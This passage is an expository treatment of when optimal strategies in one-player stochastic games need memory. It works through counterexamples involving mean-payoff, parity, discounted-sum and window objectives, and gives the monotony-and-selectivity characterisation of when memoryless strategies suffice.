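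Memory can also be needed when the player has to visit each of several targets at least once. In the three-state arena, a player who has to visit both side states must know which one is left. In *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, Graf, Lin and Majumdar (2026) handle such goals by adding one bit per target to the state, to record whether the player has visited that target. With $n$ targets, the enlarged arena has up to $2^n$ copies of each state.

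### Two long-run averages

Each move now has two rewards. The loop at the left-hand state gives $(2,0)$, the loop at the right-hand state gives $(0,2)$, and moving between the states in either direction gives $(0,0)$. The player wants the long-run average of each reward to be at least 1. *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* (2010) uses an arena of this kind to show that a player may need infinite memory.

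A player who stays in one state gets an average of 2 for one reward and 0 for the other. A player who moves at every step gets 0 for both. Suppose instead that the player takes the left loop $k$ times, moves right, takes the right loop $k$ times and moves back. This round takes $2k+2$ steps and earns $2k$ of each reward, so both averages are

$$\frac{2k}{2k+2}=\frac{k}{k+1}.$$

Blocks of length 9 give 0.9 and blocks of length 99 give 0.99.

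No finite-memory strategy achieves 1. With $m$ memory states, the play has at most $2m$ combinations of state and memory, so under a pure strategy it eventually repeats a cycle of at most $2m$ steps. If the cycle includes both states, at least two of its steps are moves with reward 0. The two averages add up to at most $2(1-1/m)$, so the smaller one is at most $1-1/m$. Blocks of length $m-1$ attain this bound.

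Random choices do not help a player with finite memory, because a play that keeps visiting both states still spends a positive fraction of its time moving between them. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2016) describes an arena without chance in which every finite-memory strategy wins with probability 0, while a strategy with infinite memory wins with probability 1.

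To reach 1, the player starts with blocks of length 1 and makes them one step longer each round. After $n$ rounds, they have taken $n(n+3)$ steps and earned $n(n+1)$ of each reward, so both averages are $(n+1)/(n+3)$. In the middle of a round, the two reward totals differ only by an amount proportional to $n$, which is negligible compared with the roughly $n^2$ steps taken. Both averages therefore converge to 1.

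*Energy mean-payoff games* (2019) applies the same strategy to a player who must keep one running total, such as a battery level, from falling below 0 and also achieve a lower average of at least 0 for another reward. The player alternates between two cycles, repeating each $Z$ times in round $Z$. The total of the other reward can fall to about $-3Z$ during that round, but the round begins only after $(Z-1)(Z+2)$ steps, so the loss per step tends to 0.

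However, the blocks must not grow too fast if the player wants both lower averages to be at least 1. With the blocks of length $k!$ from the earlier examples, each average swings between nearly 0 and nearly 2, so both lower averages are 0. These blocks are ideal for a player who cares about upper averages instead, since both of those are 2.

Such swings can make infinite memory necessary even when switching is free. *Finite-Memory Strategy Synthesis for Robust Multidimensional Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2012) considers one state with two loops, which we can read as having costs $(9,1)$ and $(1,9)$. The player wants to minimize the larger of the two lower average costs. With finite memory, both averages converge and they add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. With unlimited memory, the player can take the second loop until the average of the first cost falls to 2, then take the first loop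 until the average of the second cost falls to 2, and keep alternating this way. Each average returns to 2 or below infinitely often, so both lower averages are at most 2.

### Asking only for expected averages

In the two-state arena, a player who wants only the *expected* averages to be at least 1 can toss a fair coin once, at the start, and stay forever in the left-hand state after heads or the right-hand state after tails. The averages are $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$ with equal probability, so each has expectation 1. But this strategy does not help a player who needs both rewards in the same play, because no play has both averages at 1 or above.

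In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) prove that if $d$ payoffs have finite expectations under every strategy, a player can obtain any achievable list of expected payoffs by choosing at random, at the start, among at most $d+1$ pure strategies and then following the chosen one. Their example is a commuter during a rail strike who wants to be on time with a probability above 90% and to have an expected journey of less than 27 minutes. No pure strategy does both, but the commuter can do both by choosing at random between waiting for the train however long it takes and trying the train twice before cycling. The pure strategies in the mixture may need memory, as the second one does here.

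### An average reward with a recurring duty

Maximizing a single long-run average can also require infinite memory if the player must repeat some action infinitely often. Suppose an arena has one state with two loops, "work" with reward 1 and "service" with reward 0. The player's payoff is the long-run average reward if service happens infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. Both pure memoryless strategies yield 0, because always choosing work violates the service condition and always choosing service gives an average of 0.

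Servicing at every $m$-th step earns $1-1/m$ and takes $m$ memory states. Servicing only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … earns 1. After 1,024 steps the player has serviced 11 times and averages about 0.989, and this average approaches 1 as play continues. A pure finite-memory strategy has a longest gap between services, so it earns less than 1. The cleaning robot that had to keep visiting target states faced the same difficulty.

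In the literature, the condition that the player must meet while maximising the average is usually a parity condition, and the combined objective is called mean-payoff parity. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) builds a winning strategy for arenas with chance by switching in rounds between two pure memoryless strategies, one that maximises the average and one that reaches the required priority. Finite memory can still be optimal if meeting the parity condition does not lower the best achievable average. *Measuring and Synthesizing Systems in Probabilistic Environments* (2010) shows that this is the only case in which finite memory can be optimal within a part of an arena where the player can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, the player could do better by spending ever longer periods maximising the average between visits to the required priority.

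The memory the player needs also depends on whether the average must be *at least* zero or *above* zero. Suppose working has reward 0, servicing has reward $-1$, and the average must be at least 0. Servicing at any fixed frequency makes the average negative, so the player has to service ever more rarely. Dantam and Mayr (2026), in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*, give losses of 1 at times $2^n$ as the typical case and note that the at-least-zero version requires infinite memory even without chance.

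Now suppose that working pays 1, servicing pays $-1000$, and the average must be above 0. Working 1,001 times between services is enough. A pure strategy has to count these moves, which takes 1,002 memory states, although 1,000 has only ten binary digits. In general, pure strategies that win with probability 1 may need memory exponential in the size of the arena's description, and exponential memory is always enough.

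Dantam and Mayr's new result is that a memoryless player who randomises can win with probability 1 whenever any strategy can, even when several averages must all be positive. Here, servicing with probability $1/2000$ at each step gives an average of 0.4995. Their proof uses the slack in the strict inequality. In a part of the arena that the player never has to leave, the player can give every action a small positive probability and still keep the averages positive. The play then visits every state there infinitely often, including those with the required priority. When the average only has to be at least 0, there may be no slack.

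A player who wants to *prevent* this combination of positive average and parity needs neither memory nor dice, because the opposite goal is submixing.

### A reputation that fades

In *Discounting the Past*, Dohmen and Trivedi (2021) study a player whom others judge mainly on recent behaviour, such as a politician whose past popularity voters gradually forget. After rewards $r_0,\ldots,r_n$, the player's reputation is

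$$R_n=r_n+\gamma r_{n-1}+\gamma^2r_{n-2}+\ldots+\gamma^nr_0,$$

with $\gamma<1$. We take the payoff to be the upper limit of $R_n$, the highest level to which the reputation keeps returning. It is prefix-independent, since the effect of any early reward shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ at each step.

The counterexample, with signs reversed so that the player maximises, has two states. In the first, the player chooses between a steady move, which has reward 1 and stays in that state, and a flashy move, which has reward 2 and leads to the second state. The only action in the second state has reward $-4$ and leads back to the first. Let $\gamma=1/2$. Always choosing the steady move makes the reputation converge to 2. Always choosing the flashy move makes it alternate between $-4$ and 0 in the limit, for a payoff of 0.

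The player can do better by building up the reputation with steady moves before making a flashy move. If the reputation is close to 2, the flashy move raises it to nearly $2+\tfrac12\cdot2=3$. The next step ruins it, but the player can build it up again. With $n$ steady moves before each flashy one, the payoff is $12(2^n-1)/(2^{n+2}-1)$.

| Steady moves before each flashy move | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
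|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 0 | 1.71 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.93 |

Letting the steady runs grow without bound gives 3, the best possible value. A pure finite-memory strategy either stops making flashy moves or makes them after steady runs of bounded length, so it earns less than 3.

A randomised memoryless strategy that tosses a coin at every visit earns 3, because with probability 1 it produces steady runs of every length infinitely often, each followed by a flashy move. Dohmen and Trivedi argue that randomised memoryless strategies do no better than the two fixed choices because their payoffs must lie between 0 and 2, but this holds for a coin tossed once at the start, not at every visit. The example therefore proves that pure strategies need unbounded memory, but not that randomised ones do.

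Small changes to the payoff remove the difficulty. If only the current reward and the $\ell$ rewards before it count, the player needs to remember only a bounded part of the past. In this arena, the best possible payoff is then $3-2^{-\ell}$, which the player gets by making $\ell$ steady moves before each flashy one. If the payoff is the long-run average of $R_n$ instead of its upper limit, the player needs no memory. Each reward $r$ adds $r+\gamma r+\gamma^2r+\ldots=r/(1-\gamma)$ to the sum of all reputations, so the payoff is the ordinary average reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

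### A promise for every play and a promise with probability 1

A play can have a good long-run average and still contain arbitrarily long bad stretches. Window-average goals rule these out. Given a threshold $\lambda$ and a window length $\ell$, they require that, from some point on, every position in the play starts a stretch of at most $\ell$ steps whose average is at least $\lambda$. In the *fixed* version $\ell$ is given, and in the *bounded* version the condition must hold for some finite $\ell$.

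*Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) combines two such requirements. The player must meet a low threshold *surely*, meaning on every possible play, and a higher threshold *almost surely*, meaning with probability 1. The arenas include chance, but the probabilities don't matter for the sure requirement, because it also covers plays of probability 0.

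In one example, the player can repeat a loop with reward 1 or leave it to try to reach a state that gives reward 5 forever. Each attempt succeeds or fails at random, and a failed attempt returns the player to the loop after three moves with reward $-10$ each. The goal requires the bounded window average to be at least 0 surely and at least 5 almost surely.

Taking the loop forever meets the sure requirement, and trying again immediately after every failure meets the almost-sure one. Both strategies are pure and memoryless, but neither meets both requirements. The first never reaches the state that pays 5. The second allows a play in which every attempt fails and the total loss grows without bound. That play has probability 0, so it would not affect an expected payoff, but it violates the sure requirement.

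The player can satisfy both by taking the loop 30 times before each attempt, which offsets a loss of 30. This takes 31 memory states, the fewest possible. If the way back has $n$ intermediate states and each move with a negative reward gives $-w$, the player needs at least $(n+2)w+1$ memory states. The memory needed therefore grows with the size of both the arena and the rewards, although neither requirement alone needs any. Gaba also proves an upper bound proportional to $|S|^3w$, where $w$ is the largest absolute reward. Tossing a coin cannot replace the counter, because the coin could still make the player leave too early every time.

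Even with a fixed window of length 2, the memory needed can grow with the number of states. Gaba constructs an arena in which the player keeps returning to a hub. A loss of $n$ on the way to the hub must be followed immediately by a gain of at least $n$, and the move that gains exactly $n$ makes the next loss $n-1$. The player reduces the loss by one on each return until the last gain, of 1, leads to another attempt at the better state. This takes $n$ different actions at the hub, and so $n$ memory states, in an arena with $n+3$ states.

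Sometimes the two requirements are incompatible, but the player can come as close as desired to meeting both. Suppose each attempt to reach the better state briefly breaks the sure requirement, and no later move can repair that window. Finitely many breaches do no harm, since the requirement applies only from some point on, but a player who never gives up risks infinitely many. The player can instead make up to $N$ attempts and then settle for the lower threshold. If each attempt succeeds with probability $1/2$, ten attempts reach the higher threshold with probability above 0.999. No strategy that meets the sure requirement achieves probability 1, and getting closer to 1 requires a larger counter to track the attempts. In larger arenas the necessary memory can be exponential in the number of states, because success may depend on a long run of lucky moves.

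## Counterexamples that arise only with chance

Pure memoryless strategies can be enough for a payoff function in every arena without chance and still fail in an arena with chance. Very small arenas show this, and they refute the conjecture at the end of Gimbert's 2007 paper that strategies enough in every arena without chance are also enough in every arena with it. An arena without chance in which a payoff function needs memory already shows that pure memoryless strategies are not enough in general, but a search for counterexamples has to include arenas with chance as well.

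### Trying exactly once

Florian Horn showed Gimbert and Zielonka an arena in which the player faces the same decision again and again. "Idle" shows the colour 0, and "try" shows 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. The player wins if 1 appears at least once and 2 never does. (To let chance pick a colour, an arena needs an extra state for each possible colour. We leave these states out and count a random move as one step.)

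Trying exactly once wins with probability 1/2. No strategy does better, because a player has to try at least once to win, and the first try shows 2 half the time. This strategy needs one bit of memory to record whether the player has already tried.

Every memoryless strategy wins with probability 0. A player who always idles never sees 1. A player who tries with probability $p>0$ on each visit avoids 2 for $n$ visits with probability $(1-p/2)^n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Randomizing therefore doesn't help here, unlike in the three-state arena, where a coin toss could replace the bit of memory.

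### When the largest colour must be even

Horn's goal is a weak parity condition, which depends on whether the largest colour ever seen is odd or even. An ordinary parity condition counts only colours that recur for ever, but here a single occurrence matters. The condition is therefore not prefix-independent, so the submixing theorem does not apply to it.

Suppose the player wants the largest colour to be even. Without chance, the following rule gives an optimal pure memoryless strategy. In each state, the player finds the largest even number that could be the largest colour from there on, and takes a shortest route to that colour. If there is no such number, the player keeps the largest colour as low as possible.

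Bouyer and colleagues show why the past makes no difference to this rule. Let $m$ be the largest colour so far. If $m$ is even or smaller than $e$, the rule wins. If $m$ is odd and larger than $e$, no continuation wins, because winning would require an even maximum above $m$. If no even maximum is available, the player can win only if $m$ is even and exceeds every later colour, so keeping later colours low is best.

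When chance is involved, each plan gives a lottery over largest colours, and the best lottery can depend on $m$. Bouyer and colleagues give an example in which the player should take a risk only after seeing a 1. In one such arena, chance first shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The player then chooses between $a$, which shows 0, and $b$, which shows 2 or 3 with equal probability. After that, only 0 appears.

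| First colour | Probability of winning with $a$ | Probability of winning with $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A player who remembers the first colour chooses $a$ after 0 and $b$ after 1, and wins with probability $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$. A memoryless player who chooses $b$ with probability $p$ wins with probability

$$\tfrac12\Big((1-p)+\tfrac p2\Big)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac p2=\tfrac12,$$

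whatever $p$ is. (Remembering the largest colour so far is enough for weak parity in every finite arena.)

### A discounted sum that must not be negative

A player who maximises the expected discounted reward never needs memory. Suppose the player instead maximises the probability that the discounted sum is at least 0. Without chance, a pure memoryless strategy that maximises the sum is still optimal, because if its sum is negative, so is the sum of every other strategy.

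This reasoning fails in arenas with chance. Let the discount factor be 1/2. The first reward is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The player then chooses between $a$, which gives 0, and $b$, which gives $+4$ or $-4$ with equal probability. All later rewards are 0.

The remaining target is what the rest of the play must be worth, measured from the current step, for the whole sum to reach 0. If the target is $q$ and the next reward is $r$, the new target is $(q-r)/d$, where $d$ is the discount factor. Here the target starts at 0, so a first reward of $+1$ changes it to $-2$, and a first reward of $-1$ changes it to $+2$.

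| Remaining target | Probability that $a$ reaches it | Probability that $b$ reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| $-4$ or less | 1 | 1 |
| above $-4$, up to 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| above 0, up to 4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| above 4 | 0 | 0 |

The player should therefore choose $a$ after $+1$ and $b$ after $-1$, which wins with probability $3/4$. As in the previous example, every memoryless strategy wins with probability $1/2$. Both actions have an expected reward of 0, so a player maximizing the expected sum could choose either. If one action were at least as good as the other in every row of the table, the player could always choose it without remembering the first reward.

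One bit is enough in this arena, but Bouyer and colleagues prove that no single memory skeleton (an automaton that reads only colours) is enough in every arena. A skeleton can reach only finitely many states by reading 1s, so for some $n<m$ it is in the same state after $n$ ones as after $m$ ones. For these $n$ and $m$, they build an arena in which chance decides whether the player sees $n$ or $m$ ones before choosing an action.

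With a discount factor of 1/2, $k$ ones leave a remaining target of $2-2^{k+1}$, which is $-2$ after a single one and $-6$ after two. Suppose the skeleton does not distinguish these two cases. Let $b$ yield $-6$, which exactly meets the target after two ones but misses it after a single one. Let $a$ yield 0 or $-8$ with equal probability, so that it wins half the time in either case. A player who knows the number of ones wins with probability $3/4$, while a player who relies on the skeleton wins with probability $1/2$.

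This argument needs ever larger rewards to rule out ever larger skeletons. If all rewards are whole numbers between $-M$ and $M$, one skeleton is enough for every arena when the discount factor is 1/2. The remaining target is then always a whole number. Later rewards can add or subtract at most $2M$, so the result is certain once the target leaves the range from $-2M$ to $2M$. The skeleton needs $4M+1$ states for the targets in this range, plus one state for "won" and one for "lost". The player wins exactly when the skeleton never reaches "lost", and avoiding a forbidden state requires no further memory.

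*Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) uses automata for goals that depend on more than one threshold. Such an automaton reads the rewards and identifies which of several intervals contains their discounted sum.

### Increasing transformations of a payoff

The threshold example also contradicts a remark in Gimbert's paper. Let $\varphi$ be a payoff function and $g$ an increasing function from real numbers to real numbers. Gimbert writes that a strategy optimal for $\varphi$ is also optimal for $g(\varphi)$, so if pure memoryless strategies are enough for $\varphi$, they are enough for $g(\varphi)$ too. His example of $g$ is the threshold function that is 1 for non-negative numbers and 0 for negative ones.

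In the arena with rewards $\pm1$ and $\pm4$, every strategy has an expected discounted sum of 0, so every strategy is optimal for the sum. But the probability of a non-negative sum ranges from $1/4$, for a player who gambles only after $+1$, to $3/4$, for one who gambles only after $-1$.

The remark is correct without chance, because a pure strategy then has a single payoff from each starting state and $g$ never reverses the order of two numbers. With chance, the player maximises $\mathbb{E}[g(\varphi)]$, which can rank lotteries differently from $\mathbb{E}[\varphi]$. One could therefore look for further counterexamples to the conjecture by applying an increasing function to a payoff for which pure memoryless strategies are enough. They will still be enough without chance, but may not be with it.

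The counterexample also works if we replace the threshold function, which is flat on either side of 0, with a strictly increasing function. The possible sums in this arena are $-3$, $-1$, 1 and 3. Suppose $g$ is strictly increasing and takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1 at these points. Choosing $a$ after $+1$ and $b$ after $-1$ then gives an expected payoff of 0.675, while every memoryless strategy gives 0.5. Only functions of the form $g(x)=\alpha x+\beta$ with $\alpha>0$ leave the ranking of all lotteries unchanged.

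Gimbert adds that increasing functions also preserve the combination of prefix-independence and submixing, and this version of the remark is correct. If a finite beginning does not affect $\varphi$, it does not affect $g(\varphi)$ either. If $w$ is an interleaving of $u$ and $v$, then

$$g(\varphi(w))\le g\big(\max\{\varphi(u),\varphi(v)\}\big)=\max\big\{g(\varphi(u)),\,g(\varphi(v))\big\}.$$

The submixing theorem therefore applies to $g(\varphi)$. For example, every finite arena has a pure memoryless strategy that maximises the probability that the upper long-run average reaches a given threshold.

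That strategy may not maximise the expected average, as in the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 forever and an even chance of either 0 forever or 3 forever. So even here, an optimal strategy for $\varphi$ need not be optimal for $g(\varphi)$.

### Prefix-independence alone does not save the conjecture

In all these counterexamples, an early event has a lasting effect on the result, but the conjecture also fails for some prefix-independent payoffs.

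Suppose the player wins if the colour sequence eventually repeats some finite block for ever. Adding or removing a finite prefix doesn't change whether the player wins. Without chance, every pure memoryless strategy wins in every finite arena, because the play must return to some state and then repeat the same cycle for ever.

Now consider an arena played in rounds. Each round begins with one 0 or two 0s, with equal probability. In both cases, the player then reaches the same state and chooses whether to add a 0 before the 1 that ends the round. A player who remembers how many 0s the round began with can add a 0 exactly when there was only one. Every round is then 0, 0, 1, and the player wins with probability 1.

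A memoryless player cannot compensate in this way, so the lengths of the rounds are random and independent. The sequence therefore settles into a repeating block with probability 0, even if the player also chooses actions at random. Here the player uses memory to cancel out the effect of chance, not to decide how much risk to take.

### Hitting a discounted sum exactly

A player may also want the discounted sum to equal a given number $t$. This goal can require memory even without chance. For example, suppose $t = 1$, the discount factor is 1/2, and the player chooses repeatedly between rewards of 0 and 1. Taking 1 first and 0 from then on gives a sum of 1, but always taking the same reward gives 0 or 2.

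*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues, 2026) shows that even finite memory may not be enough. In its example, the rewards are still 0 and 1, but the discount factor is 2/3 and the target is 3/2. The player can reach the target by taking 0 whenever the remaining target is below 1, and 1 otherwise. The remaining target then stays between 0 and 3, so its discounted value tends to 0 and the sum is exactly 3/2.

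The remaining target begins

$$\tfrac32,\ \tfrac34,\ \tfrac98,\ \tfrac3{16},\ \ldots$$

Whichever rewards the player takes, the remaining target always has an odd numerator and a denominator that doubles at every step, so it never repeats. A pure strategy with finite memory eventually repeats a cycle of rewards, which would make the remaining target repeat too, so no such strategy can win.

Randomisation does not help a player with finite memory. Once the player fixes a finite-memory strategy, the arena becomes a finite Markov chain, and Bertrand and colleagues prove that such a chain has probability 0 of hitting the target through infinitely many different remaining targets. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and where every state can reach every other. They show that, from any state in this group, either the probability of hitting a given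 target is 0 or every play's sum equals that target. In the second case, the current state determines the remaining target, so there are only finitely many of them.

The best probability a player can achieve with finite memory is therefore rational and computable. Some pure strategy achieves it with a number of memory states at most proportional to $bq^2\mu$, where $b$ is the denominator of the target, $q$ is the denominator of the discount factor and $\mu$ is the largest absolute reward. If an optimal strategy exists among all strategies, either this much memory is enough or every optimal strategy needs infinite memory.

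If strategies can use unlimited memory, computing the best probability is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as open. Given a finite set of whole-number rewards, a rational discount factor and a rational target, the problem is to decide whether some infinite sequence of these rewards has a discounted sum exactly equal to the target.

Plays whose sum equals the threshold exactly also matter when computing the probability that the sum exceeds the threshold. For a fixed finite-memory strategy, an obvious method is to look only at the first $n$ steps. Later rewards can change the sum by at most $\mu d^n/(1-d)$, so a play is decided once its sum so far is further than this from the threshold. But a play whose sum equals the threshold exactly may remain undecided for every $n$. For example, with a discount factor of 1/2 and a threshold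 of 0, the rewards 1, 1, $-6$, 0, 0, … sum to exactly 0, but this method can never rule out a later reward that would change the result.

As $n$ grows, the probability of an undecided play tends to the probability of hitting the threshold exactly, which may be positive. Bertrand and colleagues compute this limit separately and subtract it from the upper estimate. The upper and lower estimates then converge, which lets them approximate the probability of exceeding the threshold to any precision. They leave open whether this probability is always rational, and their threshold results do not yet extend to a player who still has to choose a strategy.

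## An exact test: monotony and selectivity

Some payoffs fail the submixing test even though pure memoryless strategies are enough for them, and failing to find a small counterexample does not prove that such strategies are enough. Bouyer and colleagues found an exact test. If mixing is useless for a preference, as it is for every payoff function, then pure memoryless strategies suffice in every finite one-player stochastic arena if and only if the preference is monotone and selective. This was the first such characterisation for arenas with chance. They announced it in 2021 and published the full version in 2023.

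Monotony requires that, when the player makes a choice only once, the better continuation doesn't depend on what happened before. If the player can face the same choice again, selectivity requires that switching between the options is never better than sticking to one of them.

### The two conditions

Let $w$ be a finite colour sequence and $\mu$ a distribution over infinite colour sequences. We write $w\mu$ for the lottery that starts with $w$ and continues according to $\mu$. For an arena $A$ and a state $s$, let $[A]_s$ be the set of distributions that the player can induce from $s$ when any strategy is allowed, and let $w[A]_s$ be the set of all $w\mu$ with $\mu \in [A]_s$.

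For two sets of lotteries $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$, we write $\Lambda\sqsubseteq\Lambda'$ if for every lottery in $\Lambda$ there is one in $\Lambda'$ that is at least as good. So $w[A_1]_{s_1}\sqsubseteq w[A_2]_{s_2}$ means that a player who has seen $w$ loses nothing by continuing from $s_2$ in $A_2$ instead of from $s_1$ in $A_1$.

A preference is **monotone** if, for any two finite arenas $A_1,A_2$ with starting states $s_1,s_2$,

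$$\big(\forall w:\ w[A_1]_{s_1}\sqsubseteq w[A_2]_{s_2}\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(\forall w:\ w[A_2]_{s_2}\sqsubseteq w[A_1]_{s_1}\big).$$

The preference is a total preorder, so for each $w$ at least one of the two inequalities holds. Monotony requires the same inequality to hold for every $w$.

For selectivity, glue the two arenas together at their starting states. The result, $A_1\sqcup A_2$, has a state $t$ that offers all the actions of $s_1$ and all those of $s_2$. Whenever the play returns to $t$, the player can move from one arena to the other. A preference is **selective** if, for all such arenas and every $w$,

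$$w[A_1\sqcup A_2]_t\ \sqsubseteq\ w[A_1]_{s_1}\cup w[A_2]_{s_2}.$$

In other words, the freedom to switch at $t$ is worth nothing.

Neither condition implies the other. The goal of seeing both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often is monotone, because no prefix affects it. It is not selective, because when a loop coloured $a$ is glued to a loop coloured $b$, the player must keep using both loops. The goal of seeing a single colour throughout the play is not monotone, since an $x$ loop is better after $x$ and a $y$ loop is better after $y$. But it is selective, because once the first colour has appeared, the player only has to avoid all the others. Some pure memoryless strategy is optimal for this in the glued arena, and it takes the same action at every visit to $t$.

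### The original version, without chance

Gimbert and Zielonka's *Games where you can play optimally without any memory* (2005) had already characterised the preferences for which two opponents need no memory in arenas without chance. As Randour states the result, pure memoryless strategies suffice for both players in all finite arenas exactly when the preference and its inverse are both monotone and selective. For a single player, it is enough that the player's own preference has both properties. The mixing condition is not needed here, because a pure strategy in an arena without chance produces a single sequence, not a lottery.

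The 2005 definitions do not mention arenas. *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory* (2020) points out that, in the memoryless case, all the reasoning can use colour sequences alone. Bouyer and colleagues had to include arenas in the definitions to handle chance, but they note that their definition of selectivity matches the original for pure strategies in arenas without chance.

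We use the goal that the largest colour be even to show how to check selectivity without chance. Suppose that, after $w$, some play in the glued arena wins, and let $n$ be the largest colour overall. There are three cases.

- The play never returns to $t$. Then it already stays in one of the two arenas.
- The play returns to $t$ after $n$ has appeared, possibly within $w$. If $n$ appeared in $w$, repeat any cycle from $t$ to $t$. Otherwise, repeat the cycle that contains $n$. No colour above $n$ appears.
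- The play returns to $t$, but never after $n$ has appeared. Then skip everything between the first and the last visit to $t$. The rest of the play stays in one arena and contains $n$.

In every case the player wins without switching. This argument fails in stochastic arenas, because each repetition of a cycle has a new random outcome from the same distribution, which may be worse than the last.

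### Necessity: two test arenas

Bouyer and colleagues assume that pure memoryless strategies suffice in every finite arena, then derive each condition by building one arena and looking at what an optimal strategy does there.

**Monotony.** Take two arenas $A_1,A_2$ with starting states $s_1,s_2$. We can assume that no play returns to a starting state, because we can always add a fresh copy of that state to start from. If the two arenas are equally good after every prefix, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, one of them, say $A_2$, is strictly better after some prefix $w'$. Let $w$ be any other prefix.

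We can build an arena in which two chains of states without choices, one coloured $w$ and the other $w'$, lead to the same state $t$. At $t$ the player enters $A_1$ or $A_2$ and never comes back. Some pure memoryless strategy is optimal from the beginning of both chains. After $w'$, it has to choose $A_2$. Because it is memoryless, it makes the same choice at $t$ after $w$. It is also optimal from the beginning of the chain coloured $w$, so $w[A_1]_{s_1}\sqsubseteq w[A_2]_{s_2}$. This holds for every $w$, which proves monotony.

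The proof relies on the requirement that a single strategy be optimal from all starting states.

**Selectivity.** We build one chain coloured $w$ that leads to the state $t$ of $A_1\sqcup A_2$. An optimal pure memoryless strategy takes the same action at every visit to $t$, so after the chain it stays in $A_1$ for ever or in $A_2$ for ever. Its lottery therefore belongs to $w[A_1]_{s_1}\cup w[A_2]_{s_2}$. Because the strategy is optimal, this lottery is at least as good as every lottery in $w[A_1\sqcup A_2]_t$.

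Neither half of the argument uses the condition that mixing is useless. For example, the upper limit of expected averages fails this condition, but pure memoryless strategies suffice for it, so it must be monotone and selective. We cannot use the theorem to prove that these strategies suffice, because inferring sufficiency from monotony and selectivity does require the condition.

### Sufficiency: removing one choice at a time

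Suppose that the preference is monotone and selective and that mixing is useless for it. As in the proof of Gimbert's theorem, we use induction on the number of actions beyond the one that each state must have. It is easier to prove the slightly stronger claim that every finite arena has a pure memoryless strategy that is optimal from every state *after every prefix* $w$. If each state has only one action, there is only one strategy, and it has this property.

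Otherwise, let $B$ be the arena and $t$ a state with at least two actions. For each action $a$ at $t$, let $B_a$ be the arena obtained from $B$ by removing every other action at $t$. By induction, $B_a$ has a pure memoryless strategy $\sigma_a$ that is optimal from every state after every prefix.

Monotony picks the action. Of any two arenas $B_a$ and $B_b$, started at $t$, one is at least as good as the other after every prefix. There are finitely many actions, so some action $a^*$ satisfies

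$$w[B_a]_t\sqsubseteq w[B_{a^*}]_t\qquad\text{for all }a\text{ and all }w.$$

We claim that $\sigma_{a^*}$ is optimal in $B$. Take any strategy $\tau$, any starting state and any prefix $w$, and split the plays by how they first reach $t$, if they do. The lottery under $\tau$ is

$$p\,w\mu_0+\sum_h p_h\,wv_h\mu_h.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of never reaching $t$, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of colours in that case. The sum runs over the histories $h$ that end with the first visit to $t$. Each history $h$ has probability $p_h$ and colours $v_h$, and $\mu_h$ is the distribution of the colours $\tau$ produces after $h$.

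Consider one of the terms $wv_h\mu_h$. Take a separate copy of $B_a$ for each action $a$ and glue the copies together at $t$. The current copy then records which action the player last took at $t$. A player who remembers the history knows this anyway, so the glued arena allows exactly the same lotteries from $t$ as $B$ does. Hence

$$wv_h\mu_h\ \sqsubseteq\ \bigcup_a wv_h[B_a]_t\ \sqsubseteq\ wv_h[B_{a^*}]_t\ \sqsubseteq\ wv_h\mu^*,$$

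where $\mu^*$ is what $\sigma_{a^*}$ produces from $t$. The first step is selectivity, applied repeatedly if $t$ has more than two actions. The second is the choice of $a^*$, which came from monotony. The third holds because $\sigma_{a^*}$ is optimal in $B_{a^*}$ after every prefix, including $wv_h$. This is why the induction has to carry the stronger claim.

We have improved each term separately, and because mixing is useless, replacing them all at once does not make the whole lottery worse. This condition on mixing has to cover countable mixtures because there may be infinitely many histories $h$. The new lottery results from following $\tau$ until the first visit to $t$ and $\sigma_{a^*}$ from then on. This strategy only ever takes $a^*$ at $t$, so it is a strategy in $B_{a^*}$, where $\sigma_{a^*}$ is at least as good. This completes the induction.

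The stronger claim is useful because a player who takes over a process halfway, or who has made a mistake, can keep using the same table of actions. The claim also follows whenever pure memoryless strategies suffice in all finite arenas, even if mixing is not useless. Suppose each of an arena's finitely many pure memoryless strategies failed to be optimal from some state after some prefix. We could then add each of these prefixes to the arena as a chain leading into the corresponding state. In the enlarged arena, which is still finite, no pure memoryless strategy would be optimal from the start of every chain, which contradicts the assumption.

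### Diagnosing the counterexamples

Applied to the earlier counterexamples, the test identifies which kind of choice causes the trouble.

| Goal | Without chance | With chance |
|---|---|---|
| See both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often | Fails selectivity | Fails selectivity |
| See a single colour throughout | Fails monotony | Fails monotony |
| Eventually repeat a finite block for ever | Passes | Fails selectivity |
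| Largest colour is even | Passes | Fails both |
| See 1 at least once and 2 never (Horn's goal) | Passes | Fails both |
| Discounted sum is at least 0 | Passes | Fails both |

The last three goals fail monotony because the right amount of risk depends on the past. When the largest colour must be even, a safe continuation is better after 0 and a risky one is better after 1. For the discounted sum, a safe continuation is better after a gain and a risky one is better after a loss. In Horn's arena, trying once and then idling is better at the start, but idling is better once a 1 has appeared.

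Horn's arena also fails selectivity, because trying once beats both always trying and always idling. The earlier examples for the other two goals had only one choice, so they could not show a failure of selectivity.

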